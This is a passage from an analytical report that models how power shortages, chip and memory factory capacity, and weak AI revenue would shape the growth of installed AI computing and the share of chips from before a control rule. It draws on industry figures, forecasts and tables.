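The stock reaches 254 units at the start of 2031, and pre-control chips make up 39 per cent of it. The stock's annual growth drops at first, then rises from 1.28× in 2028 to 1.45× in 2030 because each added watt goes to a better chip, whereas with flat spending growth slowed from year to year.

Shipments would fall to 28 units in 2028, less than half the 2027 total. Chip makers could produce at least 60 units and buyers could afford more, but there would be no empty places to put the chips. The obvious remaining places are those occupied by old chips.

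Replacing Nvidia's H100s with B200s lets a site compute more with the same power. An H100 draws up to 700 watts and a B200 up to 1,000, but the B200 does about 62 per cent more computing per watt. A site with enough power for 100,000 H100s could instead run 70,000 B200s and compute about 1.6 times as much. Pauses like the one in Texas strengthen the incentive to swap, because an owner who replaces chips within an existing grid connection doesn't need a new one.

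Now suppose owners remove 33.3 units of pre-control chips each year, which frees a third of the original power for new chips. In 2028, new chips get 20 units of additional power and 33.3 units of freed power, so shipments are 53.3 × 1.4 ≈ 75 units.

| Start of year | Shipped in past year, old chips stay | Stock | Pre-control share | Shipped in past year, with refits | Computing power in the sites | Pre-control share in the sites |
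|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 28 | 128 | 78% | 75 | 141 | 47% |
| 2030 | 47 | 175 | 57% | 112 | 220 | 15% |
| 2031 | 79 | 254 | 39% | 170 | 358 | 0% |

After three years, no pre-control chips remain in the original sites, although power has grown at the same rate on both paths. The refit rate of a third per year is an illustration and isn't based on any record of past refits.

Refitting also requires money. The financing scenario's flat budget, which buys 78 units in 2028 and 132 in 2030, would cover the first year's refits, but by 2030 the refits would require spending about 29 per cent above the 2027 level. If finance and electricity were both short, owners would refit more slowly and keep more old chips.

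### How good the assumptions are

The improvement of 1.4× a year matches the roughly 40 per cent that Epoch AI has measured for leading chips. EPRI bases that figure on nine widely used chips released since 2019, with a confidence interval of 30 to 60 per cent. A broader set of 47 chips from 2010 to 2023 improved by only 26 per cent a year, and the step from the H100 to the B200 was equivalent to 27 per cent a year. EPRI's higher scenario of 52 per cent includes a one-time gain from calculating in 8-bit numbers. That gain would not raise a total in H100e because H100e already uses 8-bit speed.

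If old chips keep their places, different assumptions give the following results.

| Growth in power | Improvement per watt | Shipped in 2028, 2029 and 2030 | Pre-control share at the start of 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.4× | 28, 47, 79 | 39% |
| 20% | 1.26× | 25, 38, 58 | 45% |
| 20% | 1.6× | 32, 61, 118 | 32% |
| 10% | 1.4× | 14, 22, 33 | 59% |
| 25% | 1.4× | 35, 61, 107 | 33% |

The example also simplifies the starting point by assuming that 2028 chips do 1.4 times as much per watt as the average installed chip. That average includes chips from several earlier years, so in a stock that has grown at 2.5× a year, the figure would be nearer 1.9. Shipments would then be 37, 63 and 106 units, and the share after three years would be 33 per cent instead of 39.

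For the same reason, owners gain most by refitting their oldest chips first. If the stock had grown at 2.5× a year and chips had improved at 1.4×, chips more than two years old would provide 16 per cent of the computing power and use 31 per cent of the electricity. Owners who refitted a third of their power, starting with the oldest chips, would then replace only about 18 of the 100 pre-control units, compared with 33 in the example.

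### What could prevent refitting

Chip prices are the first obstacle. Every chip bought for a new site adds to the total, but part of the purchase for a refit only replaces what the owner removes. On the example's figures, a refit in 2028 puts in 1.4 units for every unit it takes out, so the owner buys 3.5 units of new chips for each unit gained (1.4 ÷ 0.4). By 2030 this drops to about 1.6 (2.74 ÷ 1.74), because the new chips are so much better. Unless chips become cheap or the old ones sell well, many owners would do better to wait. Refits would then begin slowly with the oldest chips and speed up towards 2030, so refitting a third in the first year is probably too fast.

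Racks and cooling can also limit where new chips can be installed. A chip of Nvidia's Rubin generation draws up to 2.3 kilowatts, roughly twice as much as a Blackwell chip, according to S&P Global. The IEA reports that the power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025 and expects it to rise another fourfold by 2027. One rack can then draw as much power at its peak as 65 households and weigh more than a pickup truck. A building designed for lighter, cooler racks may have enough power for the new chips but need different cooling, wiring and floors. That work takes time, during which the part of the site being rebuilt can't run any chips.

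The value of a refit also depends on which tasks the chips run. Nvidia claims that Rubin delivers ten times Blackwell's performance per watt, which would make a refit far more attractive than a 1.4× improvement would. Nvidia's earlier claims are a reason for caution. It said that the B200 was 25 times as efficient as the H100 on certain inference tasks, while EPRI's comparison of peak speeds shows a gain of 62 per cent. But owners who run those tasks may have good reason to replace chips that still look adequate when measured in H100e.

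Contracts can delay a refit even when it would be profitable. A customer with a multi-year contract for particular chips may not accept others, and a lender may hold the old chips as security. One customer's contract with CoreWeave for A100s runs until 2029. These obstacles last only until the contracts expire and the loans are repaid.

Chips removed from one data centre can still run in another, so the pre-control share of zero at the start of 2031 applies only to the original sites. If every removed chip ran elsewhere, the world's stock would be 458 units, and the 100 pre-control units would make up 22 per cent of it. But those chips would need as much power as before, and power is scarce in this scenario. They could keep running only where newer chips wouldn't use the electricity instead, for example in small or old buildings that can't cool modern racks. If there were fewer such places,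 more removed chips would go unused and the pre-control share would be closer to zero.

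## If chip and memory factories limit growth

In this scenario, buyers have the money for new chips and the electricity to run them, but factories can't make enough chips. An AI chip combines a processor cut from an advanced silicon wafer, stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and a package that joins the two. A shortage of any one of these limits how many chips can be finished.

### From wafer to finished chip

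Production starts with a wafer, a 12-inch disc of silicon on which a factory prints the circuits of dozens of processors. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced wafers. Its processes have names such as 5 nm and 3 nm (nanometres), where a smaller number means a newer process that fits more circuitry into the same area. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells.

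The factory then cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. TSMC mounts the dies beside stacks of memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because ordinary packaging can't fit enough connections between the processor and its memory. TSMC calls this packaging method CoWoS. The stacks are made of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, and come from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

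Epoch AI assumes that a die leaves the wafer factory about ten weeks before the finished chip ships, and that packaging begins about eight weeks before shipment. *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* (Tom's Hardware) reports that a Blackwell chip takes three to four times as long to test as a Hopper chip, and that a Rubin chip could take up to seven times as long.

| Component | Main suppliers | Recent output | Planned expansion | Time needed |
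|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm and 5 nm wafers | TSMC | About 1.1 million in the last quarter of 2025 | New 3 nm factories in 2027 and 2028 | 2–3 years per factory |
| CoWoS packaging | TSMC | 65,000–75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 | 220,000–260,000 a month by the end of 2028 | Up to 8 months for equipment |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | $11.2 billion in the last quarter of 2025 | SK Hynix to double its memory wafers within five years | 4–5 years for new wafer capacity |

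The wafer and memory figures are estimates. Epoch AI estimates wafer output by dividing TSMC's revenue from each process by an assumed price per wafer, such as $20,000 for 3 nm. By this method, world output of 3 nm and 5 nm wafers rose from 2.5 million in 2024 to 3.8 million in 2025. Epoch's 3 nm figures are 4 to 13 per cent higher than those of the research firm SemiAnalysis.

The component in shortest supply has changed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) finds that packaging held back production in late 2024 and early 2025. After TSMC expanded packaging capacity, memory became the main limit. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest American designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced wafers. It expected the memory shortage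 to last through 2027 and wafers to become scarcer as Nvidia's Rubin and other new chips move to 3 nm.

### What TSMC is adding

TSMC is trying to build and equip around 20 factories at once instead of its usual four or five, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*. The company plans capital spending of $60–64 billion in 2026. For 2027, analysts expect $75 billion on average, and UBS expects $90 billion.

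TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* reports that a new 3 nm factory in Tainan, Taiwan, should start volume production in the first half of 2027, and that TSMC is converting some 5 nm equipment to 3 nm. udn lists a second factory opening in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027, another in Tainan in the first half of 2028, and one in Japan during 2028. A factory takes two to three years to build, so the factories that will supply chips in 2028 are already under construction.

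TSMC's chairman, C. C. Wei, said in October that the gap between supply and demand was still large. He said he couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders while TSMC expanded (郑 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

The machines are also arriving more slowly. Tom's Hardware reports that delivery times for chipmaking equipment have risen to as long as eight months, from three to six. By July 2026 TSMC expected to need 1.9 times as much equipment as it had first planned. Memory makers use EUV machines too, and some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's. ASML's next version, High-NA EUV, can print finer patterns, but TSMC doesn't plan to adopt it until 2030, so TSMC's expansion before then depends on the current machines.

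Packaging capacity has grown fastest. It rose almost fivefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, or 2.2× a year. Estimates of future capacity vary widely:

- 聯合新聞網's *TPU、AWS 需求強勁 法人上修台積電 CoWoS 產能預估* cites a Taiwanese brokerage that expected 180,000 wafers a month at the end of 2027 and 220,000 a year later.
- TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* relays Taiwanese press reports of 130,000 at the end of 2026 and 260,000 at the end of 2028.
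- Tom's Hardware gives a target of 227,000 for 2027 alone.

The brokerage's figures imply growth of 1.22× in 2028, and the Taiwanese press reports imply 1.41× a year over two years. Both are well below the earlier pace.

Other companies can package some of the chips that TSMC can't. Analysts cited by TecnoAndroid put the capacity of Intel's rival packaging method, EMIB-T, at the equivalent of 40,000 to 45,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2028, which would add about a sixth to TSMC's 260,000.

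### SK Hynix's forecast of a shortage until 2030

The forecasts of the longest shortage come from a company that sells memory. Chey Tae-won, chairman of the group that controls SK Hynix, said in March 2026 that new wafer capacity takes at least four to five years. He expected supply to stay more than 20 per cent short through 2030 (Digital Watch, *Memory chip shortage could last until 2030, SK chairman warns*). In June he said SK Hynix would double its memory wafer capacity within five years (NewMaxx, 2026, *SK hynix to double memory wafer capacity within five years, chairman says*).

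SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, said in July that the industry was heading for its worst-ever memory shortage and that demand would exceed supply beyond 2030 (Yang and Li, *SK Hynix CEO sees worst memory shortage in 2027*). On 27 August he said he expected the shortage to last through the end of 2030. He added that nobody knew exactly how long it would last, but that he saw no clear signs of a downturn (Borecraft, *SK hynix CEO says the memory shortage runs through the end of 2030*, 2026).

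SK Hynix benefits when people believe this forecast, because customers who fear a long shortage sign contracts earlier and accept higher prices. Kwak made his July remarks just after the company raised more than $26 billion by listing its shares in New York, as Outlook Respawn notes. But the company is spending heavily on new plants that would lose money in a glut, so it probably believes much of what it says. Still, memory makers have been through repeated booms and slumps, and the forecast depends on AI demand holding up for four more years.

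Even if the forecast is right, memory supply can grow quickly during a shortage. Suppose customers want 100 units of memory and factories make 80. A year later, customers want 250 and factories make 200. Supply is 20 per cent short of demand in both years, but it has grown 2.5×. To tell whether memory will slow AI compute, one needs to know how fast output will grow.

SK Hynix's expansion plan is more informative here than its forecasts. The company plans to double wafer capacity in five years, which means growth of about 15 per cent a year. Its output of high-bandwidth memory can grow faster than that if it moves wafers over from standard DRAM. But SemiAnalysis estimates that a gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory takes about three times the wafer capacity of a gigabyte of standard DRAM, and that the next type, HBM4, could take nearly four times. If a wafer still yielded the same amount of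 standard DRAM, switching to HBM4 would cut high-bandwidth memory output per wafer by about a quarter. SK Hynix would need about two years of expansion at 15 per cent to make up the loss.

### Outbidding phone and computer makers

AI companies can get more chips without waiting for new factories by taking capacity from other customers. This works best for processor wafers, which are also used to make chips for phones, computers and network equipment.

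AI chip designers can afford to pay more for wafers because the wafer is a small part of a chip's cost. Epoch AI estimates that by late 2025 memory made up 63 per cent of designers' component spending and processor dies only 13–14 per cent. A 10 per cent rise in wafer prices therefore adds about 1.4 per cent to an AI chip's component cost. A Taiwanese brokerage expects TSMC to raise prices by about 10 per cent for AI chips in 2027 and 5 per cent for consumer products. Tom's Hardware reports that customers who want more than their original allocation could pay up to 25 per cent extra for some wafers.

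Price and early reservations both affect who gets capacity. Wei says TSMC doesn't "pick-and-choose or play favorites among our customers" (Wccftech's *TSMC Is Pouring $56 Billion Into New Fabs*). TrendForce found that Nvidia saw the shortage coming and booked wafers, packaging and memory ahead of others, while Google and other large companies couldn't get all the parts they needed (聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：AI 競爭成供應鏈軍備賽 先進封裝、3nm 製程同步緊缺*).

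Demand for AI memory also frees processor wafers by reducing phone sales. Memory makers have shifted production towards AI, which has reduced the output of standard memory and raised its price. This makes phones more expensive, so people buy fewer of them and phone makers order fewer processors.

This source of growth is running out at 3 nm. SemiAnalysis estimated in March 2026 that AI would take just under 60 per cent of TSMC's 3 nm wafers in 2026 and 86 per cent in 2027, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*. Taking every remaining wafer would multiply AI companies' supply by at most 1 divided by their current share, or about 1.16 at the 2027 share.

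| AI's share of wafers | Largest possible increase from outbidding |
|---|---|
| 12% (all 3 nm and 5 nm wafers, 2025) | 8.3× |
| 60% (TSMC's 3 nm wafers, 2026) | 1.7× |
| 86% (TSMC's 3 nm wafers, 2027) | 1.16× |

SemiAnalysis also calculated that moving a quarter of the phone industry's 3 nm wafers to AI would yield about 700,000 more Rubin chips or 1.5 million more of Google's seventh-generation TPUs. Either would be a useful but small addition to the many millions of AI chips the world makes each year.

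The move to 2 nm may ease the shortage somewhat. Phone processors are due to switch to it, which frees 3 nm wafers, and TSMC expects its 2 nm capacity to more than double in 2027. But AI data centres also need ordinary server processors and network chips, which compete for the same wafers. The brokerage expected demand for server processors to widen TSMC's supply gap to 15–20 per cent in 2027.

AI has more room to take capacity from standard memory. TrendForce cites an estimate by Taiwan's *Commercial Times* that AI would use the equivalent of nearly 20 per cent of the world's DRAM output in 2026. That share could in principle rise fivefold, but AI servers need standard memory too, and factories have to convert their lines and stack the memory before AI chips can use it. CoWoS packaging offers the least room, because AI chips already use almost all of it.

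### More computing power from the same wafers

Better chip designs can raise total computing power even when the supply of wafers or the number of chips is fixed, but the gain depends on which is fixed. Suppose a factory has enough wafers for 1,000 chips a year, and a new design is twice as fast but needs 1.5 times as much silicon. The same wafers now yield only 667 chips, but these have a third more computing power in total than the 1,000 old ones. If the factory instead had enough wafers but could test only 1,000 chips a year, switching to the new design would double computing power.

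Performance per chip can grow much faster than performance per wafer, as Nvidia's move from the H100 to the B200 shows. The B200 performs about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations, but it contains two large dies, while the H100 has one. If the dies are about the same size, each B200 die performs only 1.25 times as many operations as the H100's. The two chips came out roughly two years apart, so performance per wafer rose by about 12 per cent a year, far less than the historical gain of 60 per cent a year for whole chips.

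A fixed supply of memory has a similar effect. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, compared with 141 on the H200, so the same supply is enough for only about half as many B300s. Each B300 is about 2.5 times as fast at 8-bit calculations, so switching from H200s to B300s raises total computing power by only about 20%.

Future chips will use still more silicon. *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap* (Tom's Hardware) reports that by 2029 TSMC expects a single package to hold 48 times as many computing transistors as a high-end 2024 package with two 7 nm dies. Using 24 dies instead of two accounts for a factor of 12, and fitting more transistors into each die accounts for the remaining factor of 4. Only the factor of 4 would help a designer who couldn't get more wafers, and it overstates recent progress because Nvidia was already using a denser process than 7 nm in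 2024.

Twelve per cent is only a rough guide to the coming years. The H100 and B200 use closely related versions of the same process, so the move to 3 nm should bring a larger gain. Better circuit designs and fewer faulty dies can also raise the computing power from each wafer.

### Broadcom's shipments and the outlook for 2027

So far, shortages have not stopped rapid growth. Epoch AI found that the total computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. Most of that growth came from shipping more chips, about 800,000, up from about 485,000. The average chip's computing power rose only 1.21×, from about 2.1 H100-equivalents to about 2.5.

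A supply chain at its absolute limit could hardly deliver 65 per cent more chips in three months. But one company can grow by taking packaging and memory that others would have used, so Broadcom's doubling doesn't show that total supply can double. A single quarter can also reflect the launch of a new product, and Broadcom expected slower growth afterwards. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* reports that Broadcom's AI chip revenue was $16.7 billion in its latest quarter and was forecast to rise 30 per cent to $21.7 billion in the next. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said the AI business might double in 2027.

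An independent forecast for the whole industry also points to strong growth until the rule begins. The research firm DIGITIMES expects companies to ship 26 million high-end AI accelerators in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. If each matched the average TPU that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter, they would provide 65 million H100-equivalents. Shipments in 2025 came to about 13 million H100-equivalents, so the compute shipped would grow about 2.2× a year. To keep growth at 2.5× a year, companies would need to ship chips that average about 3.1 H100-equivalents each, which is plausible with Rubin and other new designs on the way.

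Factories are therefore unlikely to slow growth by much before 2028. After that, AI companies will have fewer wafers to take from phone makers, and packaging capacity will probably grow more slowly.

### Higher rents keep old chips running

When new chips are scarce, customers bid up the rent on old ones. In May 2026, Josh You of Epoch AI reported a 30 per cent rise in rents. He thought the most likely cause was OpenAI and Anthropic, which were both quickly renting more capacity.

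Older chips have since become even more valuable to their owners. Thoelcke (2026), in *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*, reports that CoreWeave's prices for A100- and H100-generation chips rose 30 to 50 per cent between the second and third quarters. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said the company was "largely sold out through 2027". Oracle renewed expiring contracts at 20 per cent higher prices and kept 97.9 per cent of its AI chips in use.

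Both companies benefit when demand looks strong, and CoreWeave was seeking a loan of at least $4 billion, but Oracle's customers did agree to the higher prices. The increases don't prove that chip factories are the cause, because delays in building or powering data centres also raise rents.

Higher rents can extend a chip's working life considerably. In the earlier example, an A100 rented at $1.02 an hour cleared $2,794 a year after paying for power and space. It would clear about $4,670 if the rent rose by 30 per cent, and about $5,920 if it rose by 50 per cent. If rents then went back to falling 18 per cent a year, the chip would stay profitable for 1.3 to 2 years longer than it would have without the increase.

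Owners also have less reason to replace chips than when electricity is short. Power and space are available, so they can add new chips without removing old ones. An owner who does remove a chip can easily sell it. Chips would then be retired mostly because they fail.

### Shipments if factories fall behind

The table shows the example under different limits, again with 60 units shipped in 2027 and no retirements. The 12 per cent gain in computing power per wafer comes from comparing the H100 and B200, and the wafer growth rates come from the two packaging forecasts for 2028.

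| Assumption from 2028 | Shipped in 2028, 2029 and 2030 | Stock at the start of 2031 | Pre-control share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipments stay flat | 60, 60, 60 | 280 | 36% |
| Wafers flat, computing power per wafer up 12% a year | 67, 75, 84 | 327 | 31% |
| Wafers up 22% a year, computing power per wafer up 12% | 82, 112, 153 | 447 | 22% |
| Wafers up 41% a year, computing power per wafer up 12% | 95, 151, 238 | 584 | 17% |
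| Number of chips flat, each 1.6× as powerful every year | 96, 154, 246 | 595 | 17% |

The two middle rows with growing wafer supply also give a rough idea of how much factories could ship in 2030. If shipments grow 2.5× a year from 2025, they will reach 81 million H100-equivalents in 2027. Setting the 60 units of 2027 equal to that figure gives an output of about 210 to 320 million in 2030, compared with almost 1.3 billion if growth continued at 2.5×. The lower estimate of 210 to 320 million extends forecasts for 2028 by two years, and it would rise if Intel and others added much packaging capacity or if designs improved faster.

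The first row is the earlier flat-shipments path, used here as the limiting case for a factory shortage. It is harsher than flat wafer output. If each wafer yielded 12 per cent more computing power a year, the supply of wafers for AI would have to shrink by about 11 per cent a year to keep shipments at 60. That could happen if new chips needed much more memory for the same computing power, or if a long disruption hit factories. TSMC still does all its advanced packaging in Taiwan and flies wafers there from Arizona, so a stoppage on the island could push shipments well below 60. Without such a shock, the announced expansions make the flat path unlikely.

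## If AI earns too little to justify new chips

In this scenario, buyers cut their chip orders because AI earns less than they expected, even though factories can make enough chips, the grid can power them and lenders would finance them. This weak demand lowers the value of chips already installed, because customers no longer need all of them, whereas a shortage of new chips would raise their value.

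### The case that returns are weak

Surveys of firms provide some of the pessimists' best-known evidence. In 2025 Project NANDA, a research group at MIT, reported that 95 per cent of organisations had got no measurable return from generative AI. It relied on only about 50 interviews and 150 survey responses, so the exact percentage is unreliable. The US Census Bureau, which surveys far more firms, found in mid-2025 that fewer than one in ten American firms used AI to produce goods or services, though the share has grown since.

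Adoption surveys usually count a corner shop and a bank as one firm each, but a few large companies can account for much of the spending. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, more than half of the Fortune 500 each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in a year. Its five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $8 billion. AI revenue can therefore grow quickly while most firms buy little, but losing a few large customers can quickly reduce it.

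AI products may also take business from the companies that pay for the chips. Google's search engine now has an AI Mode, which answers questions like a chatbot. In October 2026 Google's chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, acknowledged "lower monetisation" of AI Mode queries, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth*. Revenue from search and related advertising, about half of Alphabet's total, grew at its slowest pace in five quarters, even though the number of searches was growing faster than at any time in five years. Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion in market value in a day.

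This is stronger evidence than the surveys because it comes from a company with an incentive to play the problem down. But new advertising formats often earn less at first, and Schindler said Google was working to put more ads into AI Mode. Amazon's results are harder to interpret. Its advertising business grew 11 per cent, the slowest rate since it began reporting the figure in 2022, and its online stores grew 2 per cent. Part of the slowdown came from moving its annual Prime Day sale to an earlier quarter, and the figures don't show that AI caused the rest.

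### What AI and cloud companies earn

People who disagree with the pessimists point mainly to sales by cloud companies and AI developers. In the third quarter of 2026, Google Cloud's revenue grew 103 per cent from a year earlier, up from 82 per cent in the previous quarter, and its operating profit more than tripled. Growth at Microsoft's Azure rose from 43 to 48 per cent, and at Oracle's cloud business from 47 to 62 per cent.

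Anthropic's revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.59 billion in 2025. Its third-quarter revenue rose from $1.4 billion in 2025 to $17.0 billion in 2026. The company still made an operating loss of $567 million in that last quarter, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), the company attributed the loss to a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations and $5.0 billion spent on compute rented at short notice, which costs much more than compute under multi-year contracts. The loss is poor evidence of weak demand, because a company with too few customers would not have needed to rent expensive extra capacity.

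OpenAI does not publish its financial accounts. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public* cites The Information's figures for OpenAI's 2026 sales: $5.7 billion in the first quarter, $6.7 billion in the second and $10 billion in the third.

Almost none of these figures have been audited. US rules require audited annual accounts in a prospectus, but companies publish quarterly results without a full audit. Each company also chooses its own definition of run-rate revenue, which projects recent sales over a whole year.

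| Figure | Basis | Audited |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 revenue, $4.59 billion | Annual accounts in its prospectus | Should be, under US rules |
| Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, $17.0 billion | Interim accounts in its prospectus | No |
| Growth at Google Cloud, Azure and Oracle | Companies' quarterly results | No |
| Anthropic's run rate at the end of October, $81 billion | Company's own measure | No |
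| OpenAI's third-quarter sales, $10 billion | Press report | No |
| OpenAI's run rate at the end of September, close to $50 billion | Finance chief, in an interview | No |
| OpenAI's run rate at the end of November, $50 billion | Unnamed people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal | No |

Cloud revenue and AI developers' revenue also overlap. When a customer pays Anthropic and Anthropic rents chips from Google, both companies record revenue. Developers can also pay their cloud bills with investors' money, some of which comes from the cloud companies. Google and Amazon are Anthropic's shareholders, suppliers and resellers. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, the International Monetary Fund fears that disappointing profits would hurt these linked companies in three ways, through lower share prices, debts that are harder to repay and promised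 revenue that never arrives.

Cloud growth is therefore weak evidence that the final users of AI are profiting. Anthropic's sales are better evidence, because most of its customers pay by usage and can cut back. Even so, a growing bill shows only that the customer expects AI to be worth the money.

### Where UBS's warning signs stand

The investment bank UBS named three signs that AI investment could be approaching a lasting turn, according to Asianet Newsable. The first is a marked slowdown in AI developers' revenue growth, which has partly happened. Anthropic's revenue grew 144 per cent in the second quarter and 47 per cent in the third, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Growth of 47 per cent a quarter would still multiply revenue by 4.7 in a year. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* puts the company's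 run rate at $71 billion at the end of September and $81 billion a month later. At that pace, revenue would grow about 48 per cent in three months, so growth did not slow further in October.

OpenAI looks weaker. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* reports that its run rate stayed at about $50 billion through October and November, nearly 20 per cent below its internal target for the quarter. The article's unnamed sources mainly blamed the poor reception of OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2, so some customers may have chosen a rival instead of spending less on AI. If OpenAI's run rate was $50 billion at the end of October, the two companies' combined run rate rose from $121 billion to $131 billion that month. At that pace it would grow 2.6× in a year, but one month is too short for a forecast, and the two companies may calculate their run rates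 differently.

UBS's second sign, falling use of cloud capacity, had not appeared by November. Nearly all of Oracle's AI chips were in use, and CoreWeave had little left to sell before 2028. CoreWeave also had $132.5 billion of contracted revenue still to come, according to Thoelcke. But such contracts can hide falling demand for a while, because a customer may pay for chips it hardly uses. OpenAI has committed to about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, or more than $180 billion a year. If its revenue stayed at $50 billion, its suppliers could keep reporting full order books until it stopped paying.

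The third sign would be that AI prices fall but usage doesn't grow enough to fill the growing capacity. Prices have certainly fallen. The research firm Morningstar estimates that processing a given amount of text at the same level of performance cost $17 at the end of 2024 and costs 50 cents now. To spend the same sum at the new price, customers must buy 34 times as much, which means usage growing almost 6× a year for two years. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing well above that rate, at about 10× a year. The average price customers pay has also probably fallen more slowly than Morningstar's figure, because many switch to newer, more expensive models. More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models less than six months old.

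Anthropic's revenue grew by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters, even after price cuts and contract discounts reduced that growth by about $600 million. But cheap competitors are gaining share. On Vercel, a platform that sends developers' requests to different AI models, models that anyone can download processed 13 per cent of the text in April and more than half in August. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money spent there. The switch matters less for chip demand than for Anthropic's profits, since downloadable models also need chips to run on.

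UBS would also reconsider its spending forecasts if better algorithms sharply reduced the compute needed, if larger investments stopped producing better AI, or if worsening financial conditions limited the largest cloud companies' spending. Cheaper processing suggests that algorithms have improved, but so far customers have responded by using more of it. GPT-6.2's disappointing reception is slight evidence that larger investments have stopped producing better AI, but one model isn't enough to establish this, especially as customers had received GPT-6 well in September.

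The clearest warning has come from financial markets. In the third week of November the Nasdaq, an American share index dominated by technology companies, fell about 10 per cent, its worst week since March 2020, leaving it almost 20 per cent below its October peak. Asianet Newsable's *AI Stock Rebound Is A Chance To Reduce Big Tech Exposure* reports that UBS did not think the fall invalidated the case for AI investment, citing rising usage and cloud growth. UBS expects some delayed projects, lower prices and mergers among the smaller cloud companies, but no broad collapse. The evidence to early December fits that view, though OpenAI's two flat months came too late for UBS to have considered them fully.

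### How a bust would reach the chips

In a bust, new orders would fall first, because a developer whose revenue disappoints has little reason to add capacity and a cloud company that expects less demand can postpone its next purchase. Existing contracts would slow the decline. Anthropic expects about $452 billion of its spending commitments to fall due before the end of 2030, or about $106 billion a year, and it must pay much of this however its business performs. Its revenue run rate would need to grow by less than a third to match that annual amount, while OpenAI's would need to more than triple to match its own commitments. Both companies need more growth than this because neither can spend all its revenue on compute.

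There would then be too little work for the chips already installed. Their owners would lower rents to compete for the remaining customers, and more chips would sit idle between jobs. In the earlier example, an A100 rented out for 70 per cent of the year covered the cost of its power and space at any rent above 56 cents an hour. If customers rented it for only 40 per cent of the year, the cost of the space would be spread over fewer rented hours, and the threshold would rise to 95 cents.

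The owner might still keep the chip at 94 cents. If the owner has already built the data centre or signed a long lease, removing the chip doesn't recover the cost of the space, and few other companies would want to rent that space in a bust. Switching the chip off would save only one large cost, electricity, which is about 5 cents an hour. An owner would therefore accept almost any rent above that, and could leave the chip switched off in its rack when nobody wanted to use it. Owners would start removing chips on a large scale only when leases ended or they closed whole sites.

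### Who would buy used chips

Some owners would sell their chips. *AI Chip Lifespans*, a note by Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, challenges Nvidia's argument that old chips hold their value because other users buy them. He argues that this works only if there are enough buyers, new chips arrive no faster than those buyers can absorb the old ones, and rents for old chips reflect real demand.

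Kshirsagar doubts all three. Nvidia's data-centre sales had passed $115 billion a year, far more than the usual buyers of older chips could absorb, and most businesses rent computing instead of owning it. A buyer also needs power, cooling, network equipment and skilled staff. The companies that have all these are mostly the ones with chips to sell, so few outsiders can take the surplus.

Kshirsagar's evidence from rents has become less convincing. In December 2025 an H100 rented for about $2.10 an hour and an A100 for $1.35. He concluded that prices had fallen to running costs plus a small margin, and that H100s would become uneconomical in data centres short of power once Blackwell chips became common. But $1.35 was more than twice what an A100 needed to cover its power and space in the earlier example, and CoreWeave's prices for both generations have since risen sharply.

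But those rises happened because demand exceeded supply, and in this scenario supply exceeds demand. Kshirsagar compares chips with Tesla's cars. When Tesla cut the price of new cars, used ones lost 25 to 30 per cent of their value in a year, because buyers could get a new car for the old price of a used one. Chip makers with unsold stock might cut prices too, which would make used chips even cheaper. On the other hand, his argument that efficient new chips push out old ones applies where electricity is scarce. In a bust caused by weak demand, data centres have power to spare, so they can keep old chips installed without taking power from new ones.

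Neoclouds would probably fail first, since they depend on rents to repay their debts. On the earlier figures, a new H100 bought for $40,000 must rent for about $2.20 an hour, 70 per cent of the time, to cover its running costs and its purchase with interest over five years. If a liquidator sold the same chip for $8,000 and it lasted another five years, the new owner would need only about 89 cents an hour. That owner could undercut companies that paid full price, which would push rents down further and might bankrupt some of them as well.

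Kshirsagar himself expects older chips to sell, but at prices too low to justify the lifespans companies assume in their accounts. Investors would lose money on these sales, but the chips would remain part of the world's stock because the buyers would keep running them. Those buyers might be universities, small AI companies or cloud companies in other countries.

### Unused fibre after 2001

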